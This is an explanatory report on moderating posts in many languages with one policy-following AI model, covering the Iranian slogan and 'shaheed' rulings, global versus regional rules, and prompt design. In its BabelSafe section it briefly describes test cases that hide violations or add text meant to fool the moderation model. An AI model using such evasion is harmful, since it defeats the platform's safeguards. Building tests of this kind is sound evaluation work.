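# Applying One Written Policy Across Languages and Cultures with a Single AI Model

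## What it means to apply one policy in every language

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform and removing or restricting posts that break its rules. Most platforms set out those rules in a written policy that lists what users may and may not post, with definitions and exceptions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes several layers of policy inside a company: broad principles for the whole platform, policies for single products, and detailed guidelines for annotators, the people who label posts to train or test a model.

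The texts that frontline reviewers use leave little room for personal judgement. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoPE* that policy teams write them as black-and-white codes so that hundreds or thousands of reviewers will reach the same result. The codes often include instructions on when to pass a case up for closer review. When a model makes the first decision, passing a case to a person is called escalation.

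A platform whose users speak dozens of languages needs reviewers for each one, and it is hard to keep their decisions consistent. A single language model working from one written policy could replace them. It would still have to apply the policy evenly across languages, and using the same text does not guarantee that.

### Classifiers and policy-following models

Until recently the standard automated tool was a classifier trained on examples. Annotators label many posts under the guidelines, and training adjusts the model's weights until its output matches their labels. The model never receives the policy text, so a policy change requires new labels and retraining. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling the old data is often impractical.

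A policy-following model takes the policy as part of its input, an approach called policy-as-prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes joining an instruction, a policy and a piece of content into one prompt, then having the model estimate the probability that the content violates the policy. Editing the policy changes the decisions without retraining. Many other moderation models are guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, often by a fixed list of harm categories. Of the eleven systems that Chakrabarti and colleagues compared, only three were built to take a policy from the user.

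Putting the policy in the prompt makes its exact wording matter more. In a large labelled dataset, the other labels tend to outweigh one annotator's misunderstanding. A prompt has no such redundancy, so its text must convey every nuance, and *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in wording can alter decisions on the same content. Applying the policy also requires knowing what a post means in Farsi or Bengali, which the model has learned from its training, if at all.

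### From GPT-4 to models sold for moderation

The first automated filters matched keywords. In 1996 residents of Scunthorpe, England, could not sign up for AOL because a profanity filter found a four-letter swear word inside the town's name. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) retell this story as a warning in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. Trained classifiers came next. Markov, Zhang and colleagues presented one of them, OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. It sorted text into set categories.

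In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* proposed a more flexible method. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples by it. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy's definitions and clarify the text. They repeat the labeling by GPT-4 and the review of differences until they are satisfied with the policy. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, suggested in Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* that social media and e-commerce platforms could use the method too. Large human workforces, often in developing countries, did most of this work at the time.

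OpenAI expected more consistent labels from a model because people interpret a policy differently and some take longer than others to absorb a change. This argument is about consistency between reviewers and does not show whether one model treats posts in different languages alike. OpenAI's announcement also cautioned that training might have left unwanted biases in the model's judgements.

*Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) described the approach as "quite brittle at present". Models lost track of long instructions, and general-purpose ones were too expensive and too slow for real-time decisions. Willner and Chakrabarti, who had led safety work at OpenAI and Meta, predicted that fast, cheap models specialised in interpreting policies would follow.

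They then helped to build one, CoPE, which their company Zentropi released in 2025. It has 9 billion parameters and returns a decision in under 200 milliseconds. It was trained on contradictory policies so that it would learn to interpret a policy rather than memorise one. OpenAI released its own policy-following model, gpt-oss-safeguard, the same year. By October 2026, Zentropi was advertising a successor to CoPE that checks a post against many policies in a single pass (*Meet CoPE-B-S1*, 2026). On the company's benchmark of how closely a model follows a customer's rules, the new model scored 0.766, against 0.634 for its predecessor. PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, has only 1.7 billion parameters and, according to Ponak and colleagues, runs fast enough for live chat.

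Large platforms have moved the same way. Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's written rule, and volunteer moderators choose whether the system flags suspected violations or removes them. Horne (2026) reported in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026. Meta has also been replacing human reviewers with AI systems, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Cost and speed were the obstacles in 2024, but they now matter much less than whether the decisions are right.

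### What consistency means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the principle that like cases deserve like treatment to Plato and Aristotle. It also points out that any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so a claim of equality is incomplete until someone specifies the respect in which they are equal. In content moderation, the policy specifies this. Consistency means deciding cases the same way when they are alike in every respect that is relevant under the policy, whatever the language.

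In an invented example, a platform has the rule "remove calls for violence against a person". Protesters in one country chant a slogan that literally wishes death on the ruler, but people there have used the phrase for decades to mean "down with" and also shout it about taxes and football referees. A user posts the slogan above a photograph of a peaceful march.

A post and its literal translation may need different labels under the same policy, because translating word for word can change what a post calls for. Suppose a post calls for a president to leave office, but its literal English translation is "Death to the president." The English version may well be a call to kill him, in which case a rule on calls for violence covers it but not the original. A consistency test that required the same label for every literal translation would then require the model to treat unlike cases alike.

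The better English match for the slogan is "Down with the president". "Death to the president", when meant in earnest, matches whatever phrase local speakers use to urge an actual killing. The model should make the same decision under policy P for any pair a and b that agree in everything P treats as relevant, so that d(P, a) = d(P, b), even if their dictionary meanings are far apart. This consistency doesn't show that the decisions are accurate, since a model that removed every post would also be perfectly consistent.

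A model may label a prompt harmful in one language and benign in another. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) translated test prompts into eleven languages and had a model, Gemma-3-12B, classify each version as harmful or benign without seeing the others. A separate automated check found that 99.6% of the translations preserved the intent or mathematical content of the original. But the model's label matched the English one for 92.6% of items, and it rated 6.7% of the prompts it had called harmful in English as benign in translation. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of this comes from the translations and how much from the model's classification mistakes.

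Some of the shift is probably cultural. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists prompts that received the top score for translation quality but may still seem more or less serious in another culture. One asks for the home address of a named partner at an American firm, which a Thai reader might not easily recognise as dangerous. Builders of multilingual tests have begun to allow for this. The translators for *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, were told to aim for cultural and contextual equivalence and to keep the intent, tone and harm of the original.

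As a further precaution, *CultureGuard* (2025) had a jury of models relabel each sample after names, festivals, idioms and other local references were replaced, and kept the sample only if the majority label matched the original. This filter produces clean pairs, but it also discards the samples whose label changed with the culture, which are the ones a platform would want to study.

### Why decisions differ

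Suppose the model leaves up "Down with the president" in English but removes the same slogan in the local language. This could happen for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

The model may have misunderstood the text by taking the slogan literally, perhaps because the phrase was rare in its training data. It then flagged a post the policy allows, which is a wrongful removal. The same weakness can cause a missed violation when the model reads a local idiom for killing someone as harmless. People who know both the language and the policy would agree on the right answer, and a better model or more context in the prompt could produce it.

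The wording of a policy may also permit two readings. "Calls for violence" could cover any words that literally demand violence, or only words that an ordinary audience would take as urging it. Two reviewers who both know how protesters use a slogan can therefore reach opposite decisions, and each can defend the result from the text. A model may be inconsistent in the same way, applying the literal reading in one language and the ordinary one in another. Understanding the languages better would not show it which reading the platform intended, so someone has to clarify the rule.

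*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) offers evidence of how common such openings are. Two models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, and when their decisions disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of it. Two of the researchers then independently judged which decision was better. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Some disputes had a clear winner. When the models split between the labels "sexual" and "porn", the researchers preferred the same model's decision in 89% of cases, but this fell to 62% for splits between "figurative" and "porn".

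The last reason is that communities disagree about what is acceptable. Suppose the platform rewrites its rule to cover "words that a reasonable person would find to encourage violence". Everyone in the country knows that the slogan means "down with". Opposition supporters regard it as ordinary protest. Relatives of an official whom a mob killed some years ago believe that chanting for a death, however it is meant, makes the next killing easier. Both groups understand the post and the rule, but they disagree about what a reasonable person would find. A model that learned what a reasonable person would think from different texts in different languages could apply one group's view in one language and the other group's view in another. The platform has to decide whose view counts, or let the answer vary by place.

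Only misunderstanding is purely the model's fault, yet a simple score of agreement between the model and human moderators counts all three as the same kind of mistake. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) similarly criticizes such scores for combining model error, disagreement among moderators and ambiguity in the policy. When the researchers checked decisions against the rules, they found that the policy supported most of the model decisions that had been counted as missed violations. They also regard some ambiguity as deliberate, since a rule based on principles has to cover cases its writers did not foresee.

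The reasons are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) proposes running several model agents on the same post and comparing their reasoning as well as their verdicts. If the agents interpret the post in the same way but reach different verdicts, the cause is probably a conflict of values, which a better model cannot resolve. If they interpret it differently, the post may be ambiguous, context may be missing, or the agents' interpretations may be erratic. The method can miss errors, because agents built on similar models could all misread the slogan in the same way and agree on the wrong answer.

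### A real case: "marg bar Khamenei"

The invented slogan closely resembles one from a real case. In July 2022, a Facebook user in a group supporting freedom for Iran posted a cartoon of the country's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, with a caption containing "marg bar", which literally means "death to" but is also customarily used to mean "down with". A moderator removed the post as a threat. The Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, overturned the removal in *Iran protest slogan* (2023).

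The moderator had applied the instructions correctly. Meta's internal guidance generally allowed "death to" statements but required moderators to remove them, whatever the context, when the target was a "high-risk person", a category that included heads of state. The public policy contained no such rule, and its rationale called for attention to language and context. A model working from the internal guidance would have consistently removed this post and others like it. Meta told the Board that it needs "bright-line" rules to moderate at scale and accepted that these rules sometimes lead it to remove speech that poses no credible threat.

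The Oversight Board concluded that no universal rule on "death to" slogans is possible. "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" uses the same words in the same language, but the novelist lives under a religious edict calling for his death and had recently survived an attempt on his life. English "death to" statements about politicians during the January 6 riot in Washington also differed, because the politicians were in danger and English speakers seldom use the phrase figuratively. These cases differ in the target, the situation and the customary use of the words. A policy can name all three as relevant without mentioning any particular language.

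Meta accepted the Board's guidance on the slogan, but noted in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader* that it has limited ability to know a speaker's intent. It changed its instructions to reviewers to say that the phrase does not break the rule in the context of protests in Iran. According to Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests*, the Board later found about 30% more Instagram posts containing the phrase than before the decision, but no significant change on Facebook pages and groups.

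### Two practical questions

Under this definition, measuring whether a single model applies a single policy consistently requires cases that match in what the policy treats as relevant, and human decisions to compare against. Literal translations match in wording but may not match in what is relevant to the policy. Few tools exist for this kind of measurement. ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety software, reports that practitioners lack reliable benchmarks for safety models in general, and that the problem is harder for models that work from each platform's own policy.

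The other question is who should decide when the policy does not settle a case. Many such cases are culturally ambiguous, because the correct decision depends on local meanings or norms that the policy does not specify. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that models should only assist or supplement human deliberation, because the same words carry different meanings in different communities and a model cannot take responsibility for a decision. Reddit already lets volunteer moderators allow automatic removal. A platform that takes a position between these two has to choose which cases the model may decide alone, which go to a person, and whether that person should come from the community that uses the words.

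## Deciding how far the rule itself should vary by place

Khat is a plant that many people in East Africa chew as a stimulant. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports that TikTok let Kenyan creators post about khat but told moderators to remove khat videos by Tanzanian creators. A platform that wants one model to moderate content from both countries has to decide whether to keep a difference like this and, if so, where to write it down.

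One global text applies the same drug rule everywhere, so khat counts as a drug in both Kenya and Tanzania or in neither. A global text with local notes keeps the single rule and adds details such as that khat counts as a drug in posts from Tanzania. Other notes might explain a slur, a protest slogan, a holiday or a legal limit. With separate regional policies, Kenya and Tanzania each have their own drug rule, and the model receives the one that applies to the post.

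A model could apply any of the three consistently. If the policy treats the country as relevant, removing a Tanzanian video and keeping an identical Kenyan one is consistent. But a platform could make almost any unequal treatment consistent by writing it into the policy, so the platform has to justify the difference before anyone measures the model.

### What each arrangement costs

A single global text takes the least work to maintain, because staff edit only one document, and users everywhere can look up the same rule. But it can conflict with national law. If one country bans something that the policy allows, the platform can remove it worldwide, break that country's law, or handle the legal demand separately from its own rules. Meta, for example, publishes a report on the removal requests it receives from courts and administrative authorities in Türkiye. A global text can also be unfair,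 because its definitions and examples may fit some places much better than others.

Local notes can correct the policy where it fits a place poorly, without creating a second policy, and they can state local legal limits. But someone has to write them, and in languages without notes, the model has only the policy text to apply. Notes also go out of date, since a slogan that is harmless one year may accompany killings the next. If the notes are internal, users cannot tell from the public policy what the platform will remove.

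Separate regional policies can follow national law most closely, but a platform with thirteen regions would have to change and test thirteen texts to add one rule on threats. People in the same conversation may also be subject to different rules. The platform must then decide whether to apply the rules for where the author is, where the readers are, or the country the post is about. TikTok went by where the video came from. Under that approach, an Iranian exile in Canada who posts a slogan about Tehran would be subject to Canadian rules. The language of a post doesn't reliably identify any of these places, since people write Arabic in both Tunisia and the Gulf, so the platform has to give the model the location as well as the text.

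### Evidence from four languages

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, studied moderation in four languages with little training data: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Its first report in the series was Elswah (2024), *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*. Elswah and colleagues later compared the languages, using 18 months of interviews with moderators, company staff and users, and a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. They found that Meta, X and YouTube generally applied one policy worldwide, with temporary exceptions for elections and crises, while TikTok, Reddit, Quora and the Indian company ShareChat adapted some of their rules to local conditions.

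The global policies had gaps that their writers probably did not notice. Tamil users said that platforms removed harassment on other grounds but left up similar harassment based on caste, because the American policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Quechua moderators worked from rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of the offensive terms in these rules were irrelevant in Quechua, and harmful Quechua expressions with no Spanish equivalent stayed up because the moderators could not point to a rule against them.

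Local rules caused different problems. TikTok divided the Middle East and North Africa into three regions and later merged two of them. Moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but keep it if it came from Tunisia. One moderator had instructions to estimate how many centimetres of cleavage were visible and then apply the rule for the country of origin. Many moderators told the researchers that they often forgot which interpretation applied to which region.

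The platform can put only the relevant regional text into the prompt, so the model would not have to memorize every region's rules. This weakens one of the main practical objections to regional policies, although people still have to write and test each text.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, went further than TikTok. It assigns people to moderate content in their native language and applies each country's norms and laws. Elswah and colleagues found that its users were largely satisfied. But JamiiForums has only three million users and relies mainly on human moderators, so its success may not carry over to a large platform.

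The survey cannot show which approach works best. About 58% of the Tamil respondents said a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 22% of the Kiswahili respondents. But companies with global rules and companies with local ones operate in both languages, and a user's report of a removal does not show whether the removal was wrong.

### The case for universal rules

Companies gave Elswah and colleagues two principled reasons for using one policy. It treats people equally, so two users who post about the same news event get the same decision wherever they live. It also protects users from their governments, because a platform that does not edit its rules for any country can refuse an authoritarian government's request to change them.

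Human rights law gives universal rules a firmer basis than the preferences of an American company. The Oversight Board judges Meta's rules by a test that international law applies to states. A restriction on speech must be clear and public, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. It must not discriminate by religion, language or national origin. Under this standard, women in the Gulf and in Tunisia have the same right to expression, regardless of local attitudes to short sleeves.

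Critics reply that identical rules can treat people unequally, as the omission of caste did. They also doubt that the rules are universal, since many originate in American law and norms. Uniform rules also may not keep out government influence. Elswah and colleagues regard this as an open question, and Meta's list of dangerous organisations and individuals, which it applies to users worldwide, includes everyone on certain United States government lists.

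### The case for local rules

Advocates of local rules point out that the same words and images mean different things, and do different amounts of harm, in different places. A global policy has to choose one meaning, usually the one its writers know. Elswah argues in *How to Moderate Cleavage on Social Media* that the technology industry has treated the Global South as an afterthought and should put people from these regions at the centre of moderation. Arabic speakers have similarly complained that Facebook was deleting posts supporting the Palestinian side during the conflict with Israel. Facebook replied that the posts contradicted its community standards, according to *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), but this does not address objections to the standards themselves.

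A platform that adopts local rules may mistake the views of a government or a majority for those of the whole community. Elswah and colleagues warn that rules adapted to national norms can suppress speech about women's rights, politics or LGBTQ+ people. Under such rules, a Gulf woman loses a place where she might challenge the dress code. One Indian company banned Tamil posts that criticised Periyar, a philosopher whom many South Indians revere, but allowed the same criticism in another Indian language. Tamil speakers who disagree with Periyar may not see the ban as respect for their culture.

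The two sides could agree about many of the cases that seem to divide them. Someone who believes in a universal ban on credible threats should still want the model to know what protesters mean by a slogan, since that is a question of fact. A platform whose list of protected characteristics omits caste can add it everywhere, without a regional policy. The two sides may still disagree about norms such as how much skin a woman may show, because people can all understand a video and still want different rules for it.

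### "Marg bar Khamenei": a local note that kept expiring

In the Iranian case, Meta's public rule prohibited threats that could lead to death, but moderators followed the confidential guidance on "high-risk" people. That category covered heads of state, election candidates, activists, journalists and people who had survived assassination attempts.

Meta removed the cartoon and also penalized the user who posted it. Its systems recorded a strike against the account, barred the user from creating content for seven days and from taking part in groups for thirty, and closed the appeal without review. Meta restored the post in August 2022, after the Oversight Board had selected the case. By then the restrictions had expired, and the government's "National Day of Hijab and Chastity", which had prompted the protests, had passed.

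Meta had long known what the slogan meant. According to the Oversight Board, Meta had temporarily allowed it three times, during the 2019 fuel price protests, the 2021 election and the water shortage protests later that year. Meta did not do so for the 2022 protests. It had grown reluctant after public criticism of "death to" statements it had permitted in an earlier crisis. In May 2022 it told its internal specialists to remove the slogan without penalising the user, but removals by ordinary reviewers still triggered penalties automatically. That September it allowed Iranians to post "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother", which the Board considered a more direct threat than the slogan.

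Meta was in effect running a global rule with local notes, but the notes were unpublished and temporary, and they did not reach all the reviewers. The Board called this reliance on allowances too ad hoc. It asked Meta to make an immediate exception for the slogan, to announce broad allowances and how long they would last, and to publish criteria for rhetorical threats against heads of state. The criteria would include how people have used the phrase in the past, whether the rest of the post criticises the government, and whether the state is repressing dissent.

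Meta allowed the slogan from 23 January 2023 and began reversing strikes. It agreed to report how many broad allowances it issued each year, but not how long they lasted. As of June 2023, it had promised only to assess whether it could publish the general criteria. The Board's criteria could also apply to the next slogan in another language, which a note on one phrase would not cover. A model would benefit from having the criteria in the policy and the established meaning of "marg bar" in a note.

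### "Shaheed": a global rule built on an English translation

People use the Arabic word "shaheed" for someone who has died in a war, an accident or an attack, or while serving a cause. Many other languages have borrowed it, and in some Muslim communities it is also a personal name. Its usual English translation is "martyr". The Oversight Board's policy opinion *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* describes the effects of a worldwide rule that Meta based on that translation.

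Meta prohibited praise of anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. Because "shaheed" is often translated as "martyr", which is usually a compliment in English, Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on the list. Users could report on listed people, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but not in posts that used the word for them. A journalist who used it in a report on a listed person's death could lose the post and receive a severe strike. Meta told the Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It acknowledged that many of the removed posts, particularly by Arabic speakers, were not meant as praise.

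A model that read Arabic better would not have helped, since the rule made the context irrelevant.

Meta began reviewing the rule in 2020, could not agree on a replacement, and asked the Board for advice in February 2023. It offered three options:

- keep the ban;
- allow the word only where one of the usual exceptions applied and the post contained no other praise and no signal of violence;
- allow the word unless the post contained other praise or a signal of violence.

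The Board chose a version of the last option and cut Meta's six proposed signals to three: an image of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or advocacy of doing so), and a reference to an attack Meta had designated as terrorist or hateful. A post with one of these signals could still qualify as reporting, neutral discussion or condemnation.

Some commenters feared that a looser rule would normalise terrorist groups and increase violence, especially in Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. The Board answered that Meta would still ban glorification, support and incitement. National security experts and others told the Board there was little evidence that using the word causes real-world harm. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, the Board delayed publication to see whether its advice still held, and concluded that it did.

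Meta then tested revised guidance on real posts from places where people often use the word "shaheed". Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* reports that the three signals captured the most potentially harmful content without disproportionately affecting speech. In July 2024 Meta committed to fully implementing the change, and the Oversight Board welcomed the end of the blanket ban. But Meta refused to publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language or region, which outsiders would need in order to check whether it was enforcing the policy evenly.

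The Board did not ask for a separate Arabic policy in this case. The revised rule is still global, and it relies on signals that are the same in every language, such as a photograph of a rifle. It also covers the other languages that borrowed the word, without a separate note for each.

### Matching the arrangement to the difference

These cases suggest that a platform should decide how far to vary each rule by place instead of choosing one arrangement for the whole policy. If words have different meanings in different places, a local note can explain them. If the danger differs, as it does between a head of state and a novelist living under a death edict, the global rule can name the circumstances that make a threat credible. A legal limit should apply only in the country that imposes it, and the platform should label it as such so that the model does not apply it elsewhere.

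A separate regional rule makes sense mainly where communities want different norms, and the platform should be prepared to publish and defend it to the people it restricts. Meta's experience in Iran also suggests giving each note a named owner and a review date. The note should stay in force until someone decides to withdraw it.

### BabelSafe: regional rules as a test

Testing whether a model can apply different rules in different places requires test cases built from those rules. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws its cases from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, including China's measures on generative AI, Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles and a Turkish draft bill. GPT-5 extracted rules from each source in its original language. Language models then wrote requests that broke a rule, along with very similar requests that complied with it. Harder versions hid the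 violation in official-sounding local prose or added text meant to fool the moderation model. The benchmark has about 51,000 cases, which also include AI responses close to the line between allowed and forbidden.

The rules come from AI regulation, not from laws on speech. Many concern the duties of AI developers, so a typical violation might be a request for help in avoiding required monitoring. Several European languages share the EU AI Act as a source. It was the only source for both Dutch and Italian, but the extraction produced ten risk categories in Dutch and thirteen in Italian, so separate regional texts can differ even when they are based on the same law.

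Five language models labelled each case under the relevant rule, and the researchers kept a case only if at least four models gave it the same label, safe or unsafe. Ten people then checked each case in a sample of 80 per language. Their individual judgements matched the labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% for borderline responses.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a moderation model, BabelGuard, on part of the data. The table shows how well the 7-billion-parameter version did when given the relevant rule. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are violations with the share of violations the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. The human agreement column averages the four types of case.

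| Language | Human agreement with labels | F1, simple requests | F1, disguised requests | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 82.4% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 84.1% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Dutch | 82.9% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| English | 83.5% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| French | 81.4% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| French (Canada) | 81.3% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| German | 80.6% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
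| Italian | 81.9% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Japanese | 80.6% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 80.1% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Portuguese | 81.5% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 80.1% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Turkish | 80.3% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The scores vary little between languages, but they come from different rules and cases, so they do not show that the model treats similar cases the same way. Scores drop much more from requests to responses than they vary between languages. BabelGuard wrongly flagged almost none of the acceptable responses but missed about half of the violations. The benchmark does not include Kiswahili, Tamil or Quechua.

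A platform that adds a country needs its model to follow rules that were absent from its training. To test this, Zhao and colleagues left a tenth of the rules out of BabelGuard's initial training. On cases under those rules, its average F1 was 0.61 without the rule in the prompt and 0.75 with it. Supplying a regional rule at the time of use helps considerably, although the new rules came from the same regulations as the ones in training. Zhao and colleagues regard handling an entirely unfamiliar regulatory system as an open problem.

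BabelSafe requires four of the five models to agree on a label, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases that matter most in deciding how far a rule should vary by place. If three models read "marg bar" as a threat and two read it as "down with", the post never enters the benchmark. A model could therefore score well on BabelSafe and still fail on slogans like this one.

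## Writing the policy so that a model can follow it

Once a platform has decided on its rules and where they should vary, it has to put them into a prompt. Its existing guidelines may not be enough. Palla and colleagues point out that language models often misread implicit cues that people understand easily. The rule in the slogan example, "Remove calls for violence against a person", depends heavily on such cues. A reviewer from the country would probably not read the slogan as a call to kill, but a model can't learn that from the rule.

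### The parts of a policy prompt

The developers of CoPE, Zentropi's small policy-following model, wrote all their training policies in one format, which also works as a template for prompts. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, each policy defines its subject, lists violations and exceptions, and gives examples of borderline cases. A platform also has to choose labels and an output format, and revise the policy text when the model makes mistakes.

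CoPE has only two labels, one for content that violates the policy and one for content that does not. More labels give moderators more information about a violation but also create more boundaries for the model to get wrong.

Definitions should be specific enough that the model has little to guess. Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a more precise rule that bans calls for violence, defines violence and lists the groups. Under the vague rule, a model can fall back on its general sense of what is offensive, which may differ between languages. Chakrabarti and colleagues also left out criteria that can't be judged from a post's text, such as whether a claim is true or what the author intended. A ban on death threats that are "meant seriously" depends on intent. The rule could instead list visible signs, such as mention of a weapon or the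 target's address. Meta's revised rule on "shaheed" similarly relies on visible signs.

Exceptions need to be as precise as the rules, and the policy should state whether an exception still applies when the post also contains a violation. Examples show which close cases violate the policy. If the policy covers many languages, some examples should be in those languages, with a note on what the words mean locally.

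A fixed output format lets software act on the decision. The prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* required one label code and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Palla and colleagues went further and restricted the model's output to the listed categories. But if every label is a verdict, the model has to guess when it does not recognise a phrase. A label such as "unclear" lets it pass the post to a person.

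OpenAI's 2023 method revises a policy by comparing the model's labels with those of experts. Chakrabarti and colleagues developed binocular labeling, which needs less expert time. They had a language model paraphrase a draft policy, and a GPT-4-based tool labelled the same posts under both versions. The team read only the posts whose labels differed, looked for the ambiguity behind each difference and revised the draft. They repeated this until the two sets of labels closely agreed. The method cannot catch a mistake that the model makes under both wordings, such as taking a slogan literally. Finding those mistakes requires people who know the language.

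### Five challenges

Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, identify five challenges in using a policy as a prompt:

1. Converting the policy into a prompt. The text has to preserve the policy's meaning in a form the model can use, and the main way to check is to compare the model's decisions with human ones.
2. Sensitivity to structure and format. Bullet points, punctuation or the order of the text can change decisions.
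3. Technological determinism. Policy teams may come to prefer rules that models handle well over rules that serve users well.
4. Changing roles. Policy writers have to learn how models behave, and engineers who edit prompts end up making policy.
5. Governance and accountability. After a bad decision, it is hard to tell whether the wording, the model's interpretation or a combination of the two was responsible.

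Technological determinism is a particular risk for a platform that serves many cultures. If models struggle with rules that depend on context, the platform may replace those rules with simpler, standard ones everywhere. Palla and colleagues compare this to the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, which pushed local stations towards mainstream norms.

One study tested how a policy's format affected GPT-4o-mini, a model that is now old, on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators at a music platform had labelled. The policy's style varied while its content stayed nearly constant. A version with sections and bullet points was the most accurate, and a verbose one was the least. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, had almost identical average accuracy (78.9% and 79.0%) but produced different labels for some of the same requests. An edit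 that leaves the overall score unchanged can therefore change decisions on particular posts, and a platform should check whether those posts are concentrated in one language.

In another test, Palla and colleagues gradually added facts and examples to the policy. Accuracy rose on average, although the effect varied by category. Extra length seems to help when it adds information, but padding seems to hurt. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several formats, keeping a library of difficult cases such as satire and regional references, and recording every prompt change and the reason for it.

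### Rules with more than one reading

Even a well-formatted rule can be ambiguous. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models disagree about what a rule requires. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and asked five open models whether chatbot replies in real English conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

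Courts face the same problem and have developed principles for reading ambiguous laws. A judge may read a law narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. A study by He and colleagues turned 12 such principles into instructions and added them to the prompt one at a time. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, giving all the models the same instruction generally made their decisions more consistent. Almost any instruction helped with some rules, but only a few helped with others. Without an instruction, the models tended to read rules broadly, but this varied by model and by rule.

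He and colleagues also tried rewriting rules. They gave one model the 12 interpretive instructions in turn and measured how much its decisions varied, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of readings that lead to decision y. For a yes-or-no decision, H is 0 when all 12 readings agree, 0.81 when they split nine to three, and 1 when they split evenly. Another model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that lowered H.

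| Original rule for a chatbot's reply | H | Revised rule | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Must not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Must respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | 0.345 | Must not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| Must minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |

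(The table shortens the rules.)

The new wordings are clearer partly because they require something different. For example, a reply that mentions torture without condemning it could break the original rule but not the revised one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the edit could change many of a platform's decisions. He and colleagues acknowledge that a rule applied more consistently may no longer match its author's intent.

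Their results suggest adding an explicit instruction to the slogan rule on whether to read phrases literally or as speakers ordinarily mean them.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-following model, reasons in writing about how the supplied policy applies to a piece of content and then gives its conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the approach comes from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by having it label content under policies and rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts.

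Developers can read the model's reasoning to see which part of a policy it misunderstood, then edit that part. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the supplied policy.

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once. A text counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every policy. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%, and the larger gpt-oss model without the extra training 32.5%.

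The model could score 46.3% and still get most individual decisions right. If it judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right about 47% of the time (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47). OpenAI does not report how many policies it used, so the accuracy per policy is unknown. The result still matters to a platform that wants to put its whole rulebook into one prompt, since any of the rules could produce a wrongful removal. These models are more than a year old, and OpenAI's per-language scores for them come from general-knowledge questions, not policy decisions.

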